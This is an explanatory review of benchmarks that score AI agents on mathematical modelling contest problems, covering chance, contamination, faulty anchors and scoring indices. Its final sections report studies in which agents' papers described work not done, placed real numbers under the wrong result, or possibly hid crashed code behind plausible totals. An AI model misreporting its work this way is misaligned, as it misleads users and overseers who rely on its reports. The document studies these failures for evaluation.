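Averaged over the seven backbone models, the students' lead on the six ModelingJudge scores was 19 points for completeness, 17 for structure, 14 for analysis, 10 for data, 6 for modelling and less than 1 for innovativeness. Completeness and structure together make up 54% of the average gap.

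The students' most consistent advantage in the quality of the solution itself is in analysis. The human papers scored 85.3, and no version of ModelingAgent scored above 74.9. On MM-Bench, however, MM-Agent had a large lead in result and bias analysis in both periods. The rubrics could explain the difference, since half of MM-Bench's dimension is about bias. The students may well have interpreted their results better but written less about bias.

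Qian and colleagues also conclude that innovativeness remains a challenge for language models, but by this judge's scores, at least, it is no harder for the agent than for prize-winning students. Innovativeness was also the human papers' lowest score, at 70.7, and ModelingAgent scored higher than that with four of the seven backbone models.

### How much could be due to chance

Neither study reports a margin of error for its comparison with human papers. The MM-Agent test had 32 problems. If it included all six from 2025, the other 26 came from 2021 to 2024.

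For each problem, subtract the human paper's score from the agent's. If the *n* differences have a mean *d* and a standard deviation *s*, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

*d* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*,

where *t* is about 2.06 for 26 problems and 2.57 for six. The published data do not include *s*. If it were 1 point, the interval would extend 0.40 either side of the mean for the older problems and 1.05 for those of 2025. Both leads on the older problems, 0.94 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 with GPT-4o, would then be too large to put down to chance. Neither of the 2025 leads, 0.90 and 0.36, would be. DeepSeek-R1's 2025 lead would need an *s* below about 0.86 to pass this test.

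The same reasoning applies to ModelingAgent. If its differences from the human papers had a standard deviation of 15 points over 68 problems, the interval would extend 3.6 points on either side. The 2.2-point gap for the best backbone model could then easily be due to chance, while the 11.6-point gap for GPT-4o could not. With only 27 human papers, the interval would extend 5.9 points on either side.

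These intervals allow for chance in the choice of problems and papers and for some variation between an agent's runs, but not for errors that push every score in the same direction. If GPT-4o underrates the rigour of student papers by one point, grading 1,000 of them would give a very precise estimate that is still one point too low. This kind of error is a bigger worry than chance for MM-Agent's results on the older problems.

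### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a problem or its published solutions in a model's training data. It matters when comparing models with students because the students first saw the problem on the opening day of the contest. A model trained on a winning paper about tennis momentum can reuse the paper's assumptions, methods and even numbers.

In the MM-Agent study, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of contamination and report the 2025 problems separately, because their backbone models had not been trained on solutions to them. The results were similar to those for 2021 to 2024. They report no systematic effect of contamination and conclude that MM-Agent performs "genuine modeling".

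A separate test on new problems is useful because it rules out the most worrying possibility, that MM-Agent can only repeat old solutions. But similar averages on old and new problems do not exclude a smaller benefit from having seen solutions to the old ones. If the 2025 problems happened to be easier, or easier to score well on, that could have raised the agent's scores enough to hide the loss of this benefit.

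The human papers help to account for differences in difficulty, though only partly, since easier problems should raise students' scores too. The students' average rose by 0.11 from the older problems to those of 2025, while MM-Agent's rose by 0.07 with DeepSeek-R1 and fell by 0.09 with GPT-4o. Relative to the students, the agent lost 0.04 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 with GPT-4o. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that contamination hardly helped DeepSeek-R1 and could explain about a third of GPT-4o's lead on the older problems.

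Scores on individual dimensions are much less stable than these averages. Relative to the students, MM-Agent lost more than 1.1 points for rigorousness with both backbone models and gained more than 1.1 for result and bias analysis. Contamination could explain the loss, because old solutions would be most useful for choosing assumptions and methods, but it could not explain the gain. Six human papers that happened to be strong on modelling and weak on bias analysis would explain both, so chance is the more likely cause.

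Six new problems are also too few to detect a moderate effect. If an agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two periods would be about ±0.65 points, which is larger than GPT-4o's lead on the older problems.

An agent that has memorised the right answer may report a more accurate number, but a judge who cannot check the number has no reason to raise the score. MM-Bench's rubric scores could therefore look the same with and without contamination, even if the solutions differed in quality.

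ModelingBench is more exposed to published solutions. Its problems date from 2000 to 2025, and Qian and colleagues average them together in their main results. ModelingAgent can also search the web, download files and read PDFs. Unless the relevant sites are blocked, it could find a winning paper while working on a problem, even if none was in its backbone model's training data. The students also had web access, so giving it to the agent is fair, but no solutions were online when they competed. Researchers could check the agent's search logs for contest papers, or give it only sources from before each contest.

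Researchers could also test for memorization by changing the problems. For example, they could keep the forestry problem's structure but shorten its horizon from 100 years to 60 and supply data for an invented forest. A solver that works from the problem itself should do about as well as before, while one that relies on a memorized paper might keep the old horizon or recommend a harvest that the new data do not support.

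The MM-Agent paper recommends adding new problems regularly, and its 2025 set already needs replacing. Models released in late 2026 may have trained on solutions to the 2025 and 2026 problems, so the 2027 contest will offer the next clearly new ones. However, award-winning papers on recent problems may be partly the work of the AI systems researchers want to compare them with. COMAP allows students to use AI tools if they disclose them, and it already had guidelines for language models in 2025.

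Papers from before 2022 are much more likely to be the students' own work, but they are also the ones models are most likely to have seen. The cleanest solution is to recruit teams to solve new problems without AI, much as *TasteVal* restricted AI help for its experts. That would be far more expensive than downloading old papers, since each problem would take three students four days. Researchers who can't afford it could at least use COMAP's disclosure rule to separate recent papers by whether their teams reported using AI.

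## Scoring the numerical answer and its feasibility

Better-chosen human papers would make the margins fairer, but a judge who reads only the reports still could not tell whether their numbers are right. A program can check the numbers directly if the agent submits them in a fixed format. This check is easiest when a problem has one correct answer.

### Problems with one correct answer

*LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (2024) introduced Mamo, a benchmark in which a language model turns a word problem into equations. A solver, which is a program for solving equations of a standard type, then computes an answer to compare with the reference answer. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour. A table takes four hours and earns $60, a chair takes two hours and earns $25, and the workshop can sell at most 20 tables. The best plan is 20 tables and 10 chairs, which earn $1,450. If the language model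 omits the limit on tables, the solver returns 25 tables and $1,500, which doesn't match the reference answer of $1,450.

Mamo covers only ordinary differential equations and linear programming, because good solvers exist for both. It leaves out partial differential equations, which have no universal solver. According to *OptSkills* (2026), Mamo's harder optimisation set has 211 undergraduate-level problems, and a formulation passes if the solver's optimum matches the reference answer. Even this narrow benchmark needed correcting, and both *OptSkills* and *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) used corrected versions of the set. The version in *Beyond Verified Answers* has 203 problems.

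A matching answer does not guarantee a correct formulation either, since a wrong constraint may leave the optimum unchanged. The larger limitation is that problems like the workshop's already state every quantity and limit the solver needs. In the forestry problem, the team has to supply them, and two teams can defend different totals.

### How TB-MathModel scores an answer

Wu and colleagues built TB-MathModel to check numerical answers to complete contest problems. Its 18 problems are A, B and C from each CUMCM and MCM from 2023 to 2025, on subjects from solar power to Olympic medals. The agent gets the original problem statement, with any figures and data files, and has four hours to finish. It works in a container, an isolated computing environment with Python but no internet access.

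The agent must return one answer file with named fields. For a problem on managing tourism in Juneau, Alaska, these include a daily limit on visitors, a visitor fee, the residents' acceptance and the total revenue. The agent sees the fields' names and types but must work out which ones matter. A program scores two to six quantities from each problem's final question, for a total of 60 across the benchmark.

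Each quantity has an anchor, a value from a human paper against which the program scores the agent's number. It also has a direction, which sets whether higher is better, lower is better, the closest value wins or only an exact match counts. Suppose a ship has to map the seabed and the anchor is a 100 km route from a student paper. Wu and colleagues give a 90 km route full marks because a shorter route is better, whereas a score based only on the difference from the anchor would mark it down as much as a 110 km route.

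Under this rule, agents don't lose marks for improving on the students. However, an agent that wrongly claims a 90 km route also gets full marks unless another check finds the mistake.

If all the anchors for a problem came from one paper, the score would treat that team's choices as the truth. Wu and colleagues therefore collected every available top-award paper for each problem, 99 in total, and could extract a scored quantity from 94 of them. The number of papers per problem ranges from 1 to 18, with a median of 4. For an agent *m* and a problem *t* with *n* usable papers, the score is

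score(*m*, *t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *R*(*m*, *p*),

where the sum runs over the papers *p*. *R*(*m*, *p*) is the weighted average closeness of the agent's answer to paper *p*, from 0 to 1, on the quantities that the paper reports.

For example, suppose a tourism problem has two equally weighted quantities, the visitor limit and the fee. Paper A reports both, and the agent's closeness is 0.9 on the limit and 0.5 on the fee, so *R* is 0.7. Paper B reports only the limit, and the agent's closeness is 1. Paper C reports only the fee, and the agent's closeness is 0.4. The agent's score is the mean over the three papers, (0.7 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.7, so each paper counts equally however many quantities it reports.

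The paper does not specify how quickly closeness falls as an answer moves away from the anchor. The main text and the appendix each refer to the other for the formula. So a score of 65% doesn't show that the agent's numbers were within 35% of the students'.

### What the feasibility check and the proofs cover

An answer can be close to a human paper and still break a rule in the problem. TB-MathModel therefore has a feasibility check for every problem, and an answer that fails it scores zero. The checks take six forms:

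- a value lies in an allowed range, such as a probability between 0 and 1
- a count is a whole number, or a yes-or-no decision is 0 or 1
- two values are in the right order, such as a peak at or above the average
- two quantities satisfy an exact equation, such as area equals number of panels times width times height
- a value belongs to a short list of permitted values
- the parts add up to the whole, such as land uses that together fill the map.

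Seven answers failed. Four were for a field of mirrors that must generate at least 60 megawatts, and these reported too little power or had a mirror below the minimum height of 2 metres. The other three were on tourism, Olympic medals and using drones to lay a smoke screen.

Wu and colleagues found the smoke screen failure with a stronger kind of test, recalculating how much the submitted plan would cover and finding that it fell short. They can do this only when the answer file contains the whole plan. The mirror field file doesn't include the layout of individual mirrors, so a file that reports 61 megawatts passes even if the agent's mirrors would produce only 40.

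A second layer consists of 624 proofs about the numbers in answer files, written in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To show that a rate of 0.043 is between 0 and 1, for instance, the system multiplies all three numbers by 1,000 and proves that 0 ≤ 43 ≤ 1,000. These proofs guard against programming errors in the feasibility check. Wu and colleagues tested them by making ten changes, each of which altered one number and broke a rule, and Lean rejected all ten.

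The proofs show only that the reported numbers obey the rules the researchers wrote down. Those rules could still be wrong, the numbers might not have come from the agent's model, and the model might not describe the real situation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither layer can establish whether a mirror field would really produce its stated power.

The total of 624 proofs is also a poor measure of how thoroughly the benchmark checks a typical problem. The system writes one proof for each checkable field, so long answer files produce many. A problem about the sex ratio of lampreys has 302 proofs, and four problems, including that one, have 511 in total. The mirror-field problem has 12, and a problem about a dragon dance has three.

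### When the human paper was wrong

In the dragon dance, a Chinese folk custom, people carry a long chain of linked benches behind a dragon's head. The problem's last question is how fast the head can move along a given path if no handle on the chain may go faster than 2 metres per second. Some handles move faster than the head in the turn, so if the fastest moves *r* times as fast, the head's speed limit is 2/*r* metres per second.

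The award-winning student paper that supplied the original anchor calculated the handle speeds only at whole seconds. It found a largest ratio of 1.422 and therefore a speed limit of 1.406 metres per second. But the ratio peaked between whole seconds, reaching 1.605 at 14.48 seconds, so the correct limit is 2/1.605, or about 1.246 metres per second. At the paper's limit of 1.406, one handle would reach 2.26 metres per second.

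Twelve of the models that Wu and colleagues evaluated found the correct limit, but each scored 49.82%. Two others matched the paper's mistake and scored 100%. The researchers then corrected the anchor.

The student paper gives the head's speed as 1.406276 and the ratio as 1.422195. Both numbers are wrong, but their product is 2.000, so they pass Wu and colleagues' feasibility check, which requires the speed times the ratio to equal 2. Wu and colleagues credit this check with exposing the mistake, but their own figures suggest it did not. Only recalculating the ratio with smaller time steps could reveal the mistake.

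The Lean proof for this equation has the same weakness, since it multiplies the same two fields. The version printed in the paper scales both numbers up by a million, which makes their product about 2 trillion, but requires the product to be between 1.98 and 2.02 million. Lean would reject that statement, so the working version must be different.

The case also gives some evidence about contamination. A model may have seen published papers in training, even if it has no internet access during the task. This matters more here than under a rubric because TB-MathModel directly rewards agreement with published answers. The twelve models that gave the correct limit cannot have copied it from the faulty paper, although they could have seen it elsewhere. The two that matched the mistake may have remembered the paper or taken the same shortcut with whole seconds.

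Correcting the anchor did not give the right answer full marks. In the final results, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash all score 83.4% on this problem, because the score now averages closeness to several student papers, some of which report other values. Those papers may contain mistakes too, or they may use a different path, which can change the answer even though the problem seems to have only one. For example, a Chinese journal article, *Research on Moving State Modeling and Path Optimization of the Folk Activity "Bench Dragon"*, shortens the turn to about 11.79 metres and finds a limit of only 0.967 metres per second.

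The crop-planting problem has a different fault. Teams had to plan several years of planting and estimate the profit twice, once assuming surplus crops go to waste and once assuming they sell at half price. Wu and colleagues found that no plan could satisfy all the constraints in the award-winning paper they had chosen as the anchor. The paper's profit figures also came from an undisclosed method. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced them with an exact optimum, calculated under the paper's limit on how much of each crop could be sold from each plot.

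| Seven-year profit, million yuan | New anchor | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus wasted | 40.4 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Surplus sold at half price | 58.7 | 66.5 | 70.4 |

Wu and colleagues write that the anchor lies between the two models' totals when surplus is sold at half price, but in the table this is true only when the surplus is wasted. With half-price sales, the models report profits 13% and 20% above the supposed maximum. No plan can beat an exact optimum under the same rules, so the agents must have interpreted the rules differently, broken one of them or miscalculated the profit. The totals alone are not enough to tell which.

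The scores are also puzzling, because GPT-5.5 averages 99.7% on this problem and DeepSeek-Flash 63.8%, although the DeepSeek plan in the table has the higher profit in both rows. Either the metrics measure closeness to a target instead of treating higher profit as always better, or the plan in the table is unlike the plans that produced DeepSeek-Flash's average.

### Results

The table shows each model's average over three runs of all 18 problems, with the standard deviation between runs. The cost is for one run of the whole benchmark.

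| Model | Score (%) | Relative index | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.58 ± 2.93 | 1.132 | $246.41 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63.11 ± 1.33 | 1.081 | $272.80 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 59.81 ± 1.25 | 1.000 | $2.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.75 ± 1.55 | 0.998 | $99.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.23 ± 1.12 | 0.953 | $23.26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.78 ± 1.30 | 0.941 | $28.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 52.66 ± 1.17 | 0.803 | $8.30 |

DeepSeek-Flash comes within five points of GPT-6 Astra at about a hundredth of the cost. Wu and colleagues warn that neighbouring rows are too close to rank with confidence, given how much scores vary between runs.

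The choice of problems adds more uncertainty than the choice of runs. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than DeepSeek-Flash on eight problems, lower on five and the same on five. It led by 36 points on Olympic medals but trailed by 30 on the timing of a prenatal test. If the 18 problems were a random sample of contest problems, the 95% confidence interval for its average lead would be about −4 to 13 points. A different set of 18 could therefore have given DeepSeek-Flash the higher average.

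Every model for which the paper gives separate results did much better on the Chinese contest, CUMCM, than on MCM. GPT-6 Astra averaged 82.9% on CUMCM and 46.2% on MCM, and DeepSeek-Flash averaged 77.0% and 42.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that CUMCM's engineering problems usually lead to well-defined numbers, while MCM problems are more open and their anchors are easier to dispute.

If so, a low MCM score can mean that the agent did badly or that good answers to the problem differ. The four models scored between 12.8% and 21.4% on a problem about estimating the use of old stairs from their wear. We cannot tell whether any of those answers was poor without knowing how closely the student papers agree.

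### The tennis vote and the human ceiling

COMAP's *Momentum in Tennis* (2024) starts from the 2023 Wimbledon final, in which Carlos Alcaraz lost the first set to Novak Djokovic 6–1, won the third 6–1, lost the fourth 6–3 and won the match in the fifth. Commentators often attribute such swings to momentum. Whether the data support this depends on the test. For example, the server usually wins more points, so a test that ignores who was serving could count an ordinary run of points won on serve as momentum.

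An agent that agrees with the ten top-award papers that found momentum scores 10/11 (90.9%), while one that agrees with the single paper that did not find it scores 1/11 (9.1%). Wu and colleagues say this difference reflects which valid statistical test the agent chose, not the quality of its modelling.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both average 36.4% on this problem. That is exactly the result of siding with the majority in one run and with the lone paper in the other two:

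(90.9 + 9.1 + 9.1)/3 = 36.4.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash average 9.1%, which means they agreed with the lone paper every time. These agents therefore disagreed with most of the students in ten of the 12 runs. They may have been right, since agreement among most of the 11 teams doesn't prove that a statistical claim is correct.

The published averages equal the mean of all 18 problem scores, including tennis, although Wu and colleagues write that they keep such split problems out of the headline ranking. Changing one verdict in one run moves a model's overall average by 1.5 points, which is almost a third of GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek-Flash and nearly half of Fable 5.1's.

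The tennis problem also shows why an agent's score of 65% does not mean it did 65% as well as the students. TB-MathModel treats 100% as the level of the human panel, but each human paper is also compared with itself, which guarantees it a match with a closeness of 1 that an agent's answer doesn't get. Scoring each human paper against only the other papers would measure human performance more fairly.

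For tennis, a paper that found momentum agrees with nine of the other ten and scores 90%. The paper that did not find it agrees with none and scores 0%. The average over all 11 papers is

(10 × 90 + 0)/11 = 81.8%.

The average award-winning paper would therefore score 81.8%, and no agent's answer could score more than 90.9%. The human average might be higher or much lower on other problems. GPT-6 Astra would be level with the students if their average across the benchmark were 65%, but far behind if it were 90%.

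Even if any answer that beats the anchor gets full marks, equally skilled teams can still average below 100%. Suppose two such teams report profits of 95 and 105, and the difference is luck. When each is scored against the other, the team with 105 gets full marks and the team with 95 loses some. Their average is below 100% because neither team can score above 100% to offset the other's loss.

Wu and colleagues already have most of the values needed for a human average. They would have to treat problems with only one usable paper separately, because there is no other paper to compare it with. For each problem, they could then report each agent's score next to the average student's.

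### The relative index

The index in the results table compares each model with DeepSeek-Flash running in opencode, one of the four harnesses in the study. If *f* is DeepSeek-Flash's score on a problem and *O* is the other model's score, both from 0 to 1, the index for that problem is

1 + (*O* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

The fraction is the share of the gap between DeepSeek-Flash's score and 100% that the other model closed. Wu and colleagues limit it to between −1 and 1, use the plain difference when DeepSeek-Flash is within 10 points of full marks, and average the results over the 18 problems. An index of 1.08 is meant to show that a model closed 8% of the gap.

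Dividing by the remaining gap gives a lot of weight to small gains on easy problems. On a problem about production decisions, DeepSeek-Flash scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.7%. This gain of 8.5 points adds 8.5/12.8, or 0.66, to the index for that problem. On the Olympic medals problem, GPT-6 Astra improved from 30.1% to 66.4%, but this gain of 36.3 points adds only 36.3/69.9, or 0.52.

The study of harnesses shows how misleading the index can be. When Wu and colleagues moved DeepSeek-Flash from opencode to Claude Code, its index rose from 1.000 to 1.081, but its main score rose by only 0.02 points. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code has the same index, with a main score 3.3 points higher. Judged by the index alone, the cheap model had caught up with Fable 5.1, even though its answers were not measurably closer to the students' than before.

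One possible explanation is that DeepSeek-Flash gained on problems where it was strong and lost on problems where it was weak. A gain of 5 points at 87% adds 0.38 to the index for that problem, while a loss of 5 points at 13% subtracts only 0.06. Together, the two changes leave the main score the same but raise the index.

The lower limit of −1 can also raise the index. Suppose the baseline scores 87% on a problem and another system scores 100%, 100% and 61% in three runs, which also averages 87%. The two good runs each count as +1, and the limit raises the bad run from −2 to −1. If the index is calculated for each run and then averaged, the result is 1.33, even though the system's average score is the same as the baseline's. The limit never reduces a gain, because no model can close more than the whole gap.

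DeepSeek-Flash in opencode has an index of exactly 1.000 by definition, so the study does not show how much the index varies by chance. Wu and colleagues could measure this by running DeepSeek-Flash in opencode three more times and calculating the index of the new runs relative to the old ones. If it came out near 1.08, Fable 5.1's index would be no evidence that Fable 5.1 is better than DeepSeek-Flash. Until this is tested, the main score is safer to quote.

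### What the score leaves out

Agents are instructed to put their modelling decisions, sensitivity analysis and conclusions in the answer file, but the program scores only the selected quantities. Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption to see how much the answer changes. In the forestry example, it would show that the advice to harvest depends on whether more than about 71% of the carbon in wood products remains there for 50 years. This threshold may be more useful to a forest manager than the total itself, but TB-MathModel gives agents no extra credit for reporting it.

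The benchmark also does not score how an agent supports its recommendation. If most student papers on the forestry problem assumed that the wood would become long-lived furniture, an agent with good evidence that the local mill makes paper would score lower for using that evidence. A contest judge who read the explanation could give the agent credit.

Agents and students may also report the same quantity in different units. In the lamprey problem, some student papers give an index of host fish near 1,080, while agents report a value between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues dropped two such quantities from the scoring. In a land-use problem, one side divides the region into a 6-by-6 grid and the other into hundreds of cells, so their cell counts are not comparable.

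Correcting the scoring raised every model's average, by between 0.05 and 2.62 points. Wu and colleagues take the increase across all models as a sign that the error was in the scoring and not in the models. They are probably right, but such uneven increases can still change the models' ranking. The largest increase is more than half of GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek-Flash.

The Juneau problem shows that units are only part of the trouble. Wu and colleagues compare one answer from each of three models with the anchor:

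| Answer | Visitors allowed per day | Visitor fee | Residents' acceptance | Sustainability score | Revenue, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 11,000 | $55 | 1.000 | 1.007 | $431.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20,000 | $20 | 0.743 | 0.900 | $369.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 16,000 | $30 | 0.938 | 0.706 | $366.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 14,000 | $30 | 0.696 | 79.1 | $458.5 |

Fable 5.1 reported sustainability on a scale from 0 to 100 and recorded that scale in its answer file. Wu and colleagues don't regard this as a mistake, because the file's specification gave no range. They propose stating the range and units of each field in advance, which would be easy to do.

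GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-Flash, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all average exactly 42.9% on this problem, and clearer units would not explain the tie. Allowing 20,000 visitors a day is a very different policy from allowing 14,000, especially for residents, but the score does not distinguish between them. The same four models tie on vegetable pricing, the dragon dance, the smoke screen and the search for a lost submersible, so five of the 18 problems have no effect on how they rank against each other.

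Wu and colleagues suggest training agents on the attempts that pass the feasibility check and score closest to the human papers. This could teach an agent to obey a problem's constraints and state its units. On the tennis problem, though, this training would reward the agent for finding momentum, whether or not it had used the better test. Training on recalculated results, such as the coverage of the smoke screen, would avoid that risk because the reward would not depend on the students' conclusions.

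## Reports that score well but are unsound

Most studies of modelling agents score a written report, which can get high marks and still be unsound. TB-MathModel instead scores numbers that agents submit in a fixed format.

### Four kinds of failure

The table lists four ways in which a report can be unsound, with invented examples from the forestry problem.

| Failure | Example | Can a grader find it from the report alone? |
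|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | The simulation crashes at year 30 | Only if the report has a visible gap or prints the faulty code |
| The model answers a different question | The plan maximises income from timber, though the problem asks about carbon | Yes, by comparing the report with the problem statement |
| The reported numbers do not come from the run | The carbon total for roof beams appears under paper | Only if the report contradicts itself; otherwise the grader needs the output files |
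| The assumptions do not fit the world | Trees grow at the same rate for 100 years | Sometimes, if the grader knows the subject or has data to compare |

An agent can hide one failure with another, for example by inventing a plausible total after a crash. An agent that admits the crash will probably score lower than one that hides it.

The same limits apply to students' MCM and ICM papers, because the judges may see code in an appendix but do not run it. To compare agents with students on all four failures, a grader would need the code and output from both.

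### Where the PMCM reports lost marks

In the PMCM study, Liu and colleagues found that the models' scores fell as the work moved from understanding a problem to solving it. The models did best at identifying and formulating problems, which the researchers say they do at a near-expert level. The models scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for assumptions, model construction and solving, and about 2 to 3 for code and the analysis of results.

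To find out why, the researchers had a language model sort the judge's comments by cause for every subtask that scored below 8 at a given stage. The next table shows how often the main causes and some rare ones occurred. Each range covers four models: Qwen3-235B, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, and o4-mini. A subtask can have several causes.

| Stage | Frequent causes of low scores | Rare causes |
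|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Not checked (67–74%); conditions missing (56–65%) | Unrealistic (0–1%) |
| Model construction | Incomplete model (46–81%); unclear variables (32–61%) | Conflict with the assumptions (0–6%) |
| Model solving | No solution that a reader can check (36–59%); steps missing (26–45%) | Unsuitable method (1–3%) |
| Code | Results not reproducible (72–76%); no usable code (58–89%) | Code does not match the model (under 1%) |
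| Result analysis | No validation or comparison (54–62%); no meaningful results (44–80%) | Results miss the goal (1–5%) |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which sometimes contradict its text. For example, according to the text, missing derivations account for more than half of the low scores in model construction, but the table gives 9% to 21%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have reasonable ideas but carry them out badly. The frequent causes support the claim about poor execution. The claim about reasonable ideas is less certain, because the rare causes are mostly ones that a reader would struggle to notice. A judge cannot discover that the code contradicts the model if the report contains no usable code. It may also take a specialist to see that an assumption is unrealistic, whereas anyone can see that the report never checks it.

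The researchers also argue that early mistakes spread because the models treat their earlier work as fixed. The procedure may partly explain this, since it had each model solve the subtasks in order and then combined the results into a report. A model that detected a bad assumption in the third subtask had little opportunity to return to the first.

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Scores for understanding the problem rose between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, but by less with each step up in size. Scores for solving, code and result analysis stayed low and showed little consistent improvement. The researchers infer that larger models alone will not close the gap.

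That inference holds only for models used in the same way. Every model worked through the same fixed procedure, and the judge saw only the finished report. If the procedure often left the program out of the report, a larger model could write better code without scoring higher. The results for o4-mini fit this explanation. The judge's comments mentioned a lack of usable code in 89% of o4-mini's low-scoring subtasks, compared with 58% to 61% for the other three models, although o4-mini was good at coding for its time. It may have included less of its code in its reports. Researchers would have to run the programs to separate the two explanations.

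### Reports that looked finished

Liu and colleagues describe three reports that scored well on MM-Bench's rubric but poorly on their own rubric. The table shows each report's stage scores, averaged over its four subtasks.

| | Tracking targets by radar | Properties of molecules | Swelling in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Problem formulation | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
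| Assumption development | 7.9 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Model construction | 8.5 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Model solving | 5.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Code implementation | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Result analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| MM-Bench's four scores | 8.5–9 | 8.5–9.5 | 8.5–10 |

The tracking report describes a sophisticated system that converts radar readings into positions, uses Kalman filters to estimate each target's movement from noisy readings and a model of motion, and predicts the target's path by simulating many possible futures. But the report omits necessary details, such as the statistical test for deciding whether a reading belongs to a target. According to Liu and colleagues, the code could not run and produced no valid output, so the report contains no evidence that the system can track targets.

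The model's design scored about 8.5 under both rubrics. Their results differed because only the PMCM criteria covered whether the solver had used the model. Even the stricter judge may have been generous, since it gave the tracking report 5.6 for result analysis in one subtask although the program had produced no valid output.

In the report on molecules, the agent answered a different question from the one posed, because it replaced the fixed cutoffs and statistical methods that the problem required. For example, solvers had to use a fixed cutoff to discard variables with too many missing values, but the agent used one that depended on the data.

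To see why the cutoffs matter, suppose 300 of 1,000 variables have values missing for more than a fifth of the molecules. Discarding all such variables removes 300, while discarding the worst tenth of the 1,000 removes only 100 and leaves 200 that affect every later step. The agent's rule might be better, but the report never compares the two rules. A grader could find this failure without running any code, by checking the method against the problem statement. MM-Bench's graders also had the problem's requirements, but no grading item covered that check.

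The medical report is the hardest to judge. In one subtask, it scored 10 for solving the model, 8 for analysing the results and 0.5 for code. It contains summary results but lacks the tables and patient group assignments that the problem required. The agent may have calculated the summary figures with a program that it left out, or it may have made them up. A grader with only the report could not tell which, and Liu and colleagues do not accuse the agent of inventing anything.

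### Programs that run and answers that are right

Liu and colleagues tested MM-Agent on optimisation problems with known answers, taken from a collection called OptiBench. The results give a rough way to distinguish better answers from better reports. The next table compares them with the agent's contest scores. It also shows the share of correct answers among the programs that ran, assuming that a program that failed could not give a correct answer.

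| | GPT-4o alone | MM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, contest problems of 2021–2024 | 6.28 | 8.47 |
| OptiBench programs that ran | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| OptiBench answers that were correct | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| Correct answers among programs that ran | 74.6% | 69.3% |

The agent closed 59% of the gap between GPT-4o's score and full marks on the contest problems, but only 6% on OptiBench. Its improvement on OptiBench ranged from 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points across problem types.

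The share of programs that ran rose by 9.7 points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 2. If the agent's other answers were as accurate as GPT-4o's, only about one in five of the additional programs that ran gave a correct answer. An agent gets an error message when its code crashes, but not when it leaves out a constraint.

The contrast is limited because OptiBench problems state the variables, the objective and the constraints, so the agent cannot gain anything by choosing better assumptions or explaining its results. Those are large parts of a contest problem, and MM-Agent may really have improved them. Liu and colleagues also changed the agent's configuration for OptiBench because the problems did not need splitting into subtasks. They do not name its backbone model for this test, though the comparison suggests GPT-4o. The results show that this kind of agent can write many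 more working programs without finding many more correct answers, but they do not show that the gain on contest problems was only presentation.

*Sci-Mind* reports a similar result on open-ended problems. When Jia and colleagues removed the debate between the agent's two critics, the share of solutions that ran fell only from 96.4% to 94.0%, but the rigour score fell from 8.92 to 7.45. When they removed the retrieval of past solutions, far fewer solutions ran, but the rigour score fell only to 8.50. An LLM judge gave the rigour scores, so they are weaker evidence than checks against known answers.

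### Numbers from the wrong place

Studies of AI-written research papers give more direct evidence about the third failure, because in some of them the researchers had access to the agents' files as well as the papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Beel and colleagues examined the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers, in 2025 and found invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the conclusions. In the same year, the benchmark MLR-Bench reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected.

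A much larger set of files became available in October 2026. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Each problem was a scientist's idea for a follow-up to an existing paper. The agent received that paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with code and logs. A grading agent checked these files against the conditions the scientist had set, which the agent being graded had also seen.

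None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents had invented the unsupported numbers. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were results:

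- 158 came from the result that the paper described
- 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run
- 6 were not in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real numbers in the wrong place. The share fell to 81% after the researchers corrected for having deliberately oversampled numbers that an automatic checker could trace. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them, so they were not necessarily invented.

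One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported the baseline's score as its own method's. A third paper reported a ratio of 1.57, but the only matching figure in the log was the 1.57 seconds that one step had taken.

Two members of the research team labelled the numbers. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled independently. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. It would have been 0.75 if the first person had not revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When that person relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original answers, 15 labels stayed the same. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the labelling errors probably do not exaggerate the number of misplaced results.

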